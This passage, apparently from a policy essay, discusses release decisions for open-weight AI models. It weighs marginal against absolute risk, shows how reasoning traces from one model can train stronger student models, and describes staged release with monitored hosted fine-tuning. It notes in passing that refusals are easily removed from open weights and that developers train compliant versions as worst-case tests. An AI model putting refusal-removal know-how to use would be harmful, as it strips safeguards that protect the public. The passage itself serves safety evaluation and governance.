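Taken far enough, however, this reasoning would rule out almost any release, because nobody can prove an upper limit on what future teachers will add. That would sacrifice the benefits of open weights, which let companies run models on their own machines and let outside researchers study them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement of the company's release policy, points out that researchers learned by working directly with open weights how easily refusals can be removed.

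The largest mathematics gains are also a poor guide to how much a model that already reasons well would improve. Qwen2.5 had received little reasoning training, while gpt-oss had received a great deal, and OpenAI's additional cybersecurity training barely improved it. A sensible margin would therefore be widest for skills where a model is weak for lack of practice, as the Qwen3 models were at agent tasks, and narrower for skills where it has already had nearly all the available training.

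Many developers instead ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already obtain, which is called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on this approach. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a second one gives attackers little new, even if both could later become dangerous.

Thinking Machines applied this standard to its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, commissioned tests from four outside organisations, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its worst-case training was narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not building dangerous skills.

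Marginal risk has a serious weakness as a standard when many developers apply it in turn, because small increases can add up. Suppose the dangerous level is 60 and the best open model is at 50. If four successive releases each add 3 points, the last one reaches 62, although every developer could truthfully say its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. The baseline rose during their study, when the releases of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking made gpt-oss look less significant.

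Comparing models' own scores also leaves out their value as teachers. Other developers used gpt-oss-120b's traces to train a 4B student that scored 83% on AIME 2025. A new open model can improve many older ones in the same way, and because its traces are complete and unrestricted, it may be a better teacher than a stronger closed model. A developer assessing marginal risk should therefore also test how much its model's traces improve other models.

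Developers stage a release to try to learn more about a model before publishing its weights, which is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence of limited access to a hosted model, then wider monitored access, and finally open weights. Z.AI followed a similar path with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and publishing the weights last.

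One possible stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the developer can monitor and stop it. The developer could also see how much other people's training improves the model before committing to release the weights.

In the Qwen2.5 example, repeated testing during a delay would have made a large difference. A developer that waited four months and then trained the 7B model as DeepSeek did would have measured about 55%, just below the invented threshold of 60%. After ten months, it could have used NVIDIA's method and measured a score well above the threshold. Defenders could also have used the delay to prepare.

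Waiting doesn't remove the problem, though, since better teachers will keep appearing after the weights are public. A developer that waits can also fall behind competitors that don't. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open models trail closed ones by only several months, so a model held back for a year may be obsolete when it comes out. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for these decisions, which means one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. And a developer under commercial pressure may treat each stage as a formality. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should let a model move to the next stage or stop it from doing so.

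Staged release is still the best way to deal with teachers that don't exist when a model is first ready, if each stage includes new worst-case training with the best traces available at the time. The developer also needs to decide in advance what result would stop the release, because that limit will be harder to set after months of preparing to publish.
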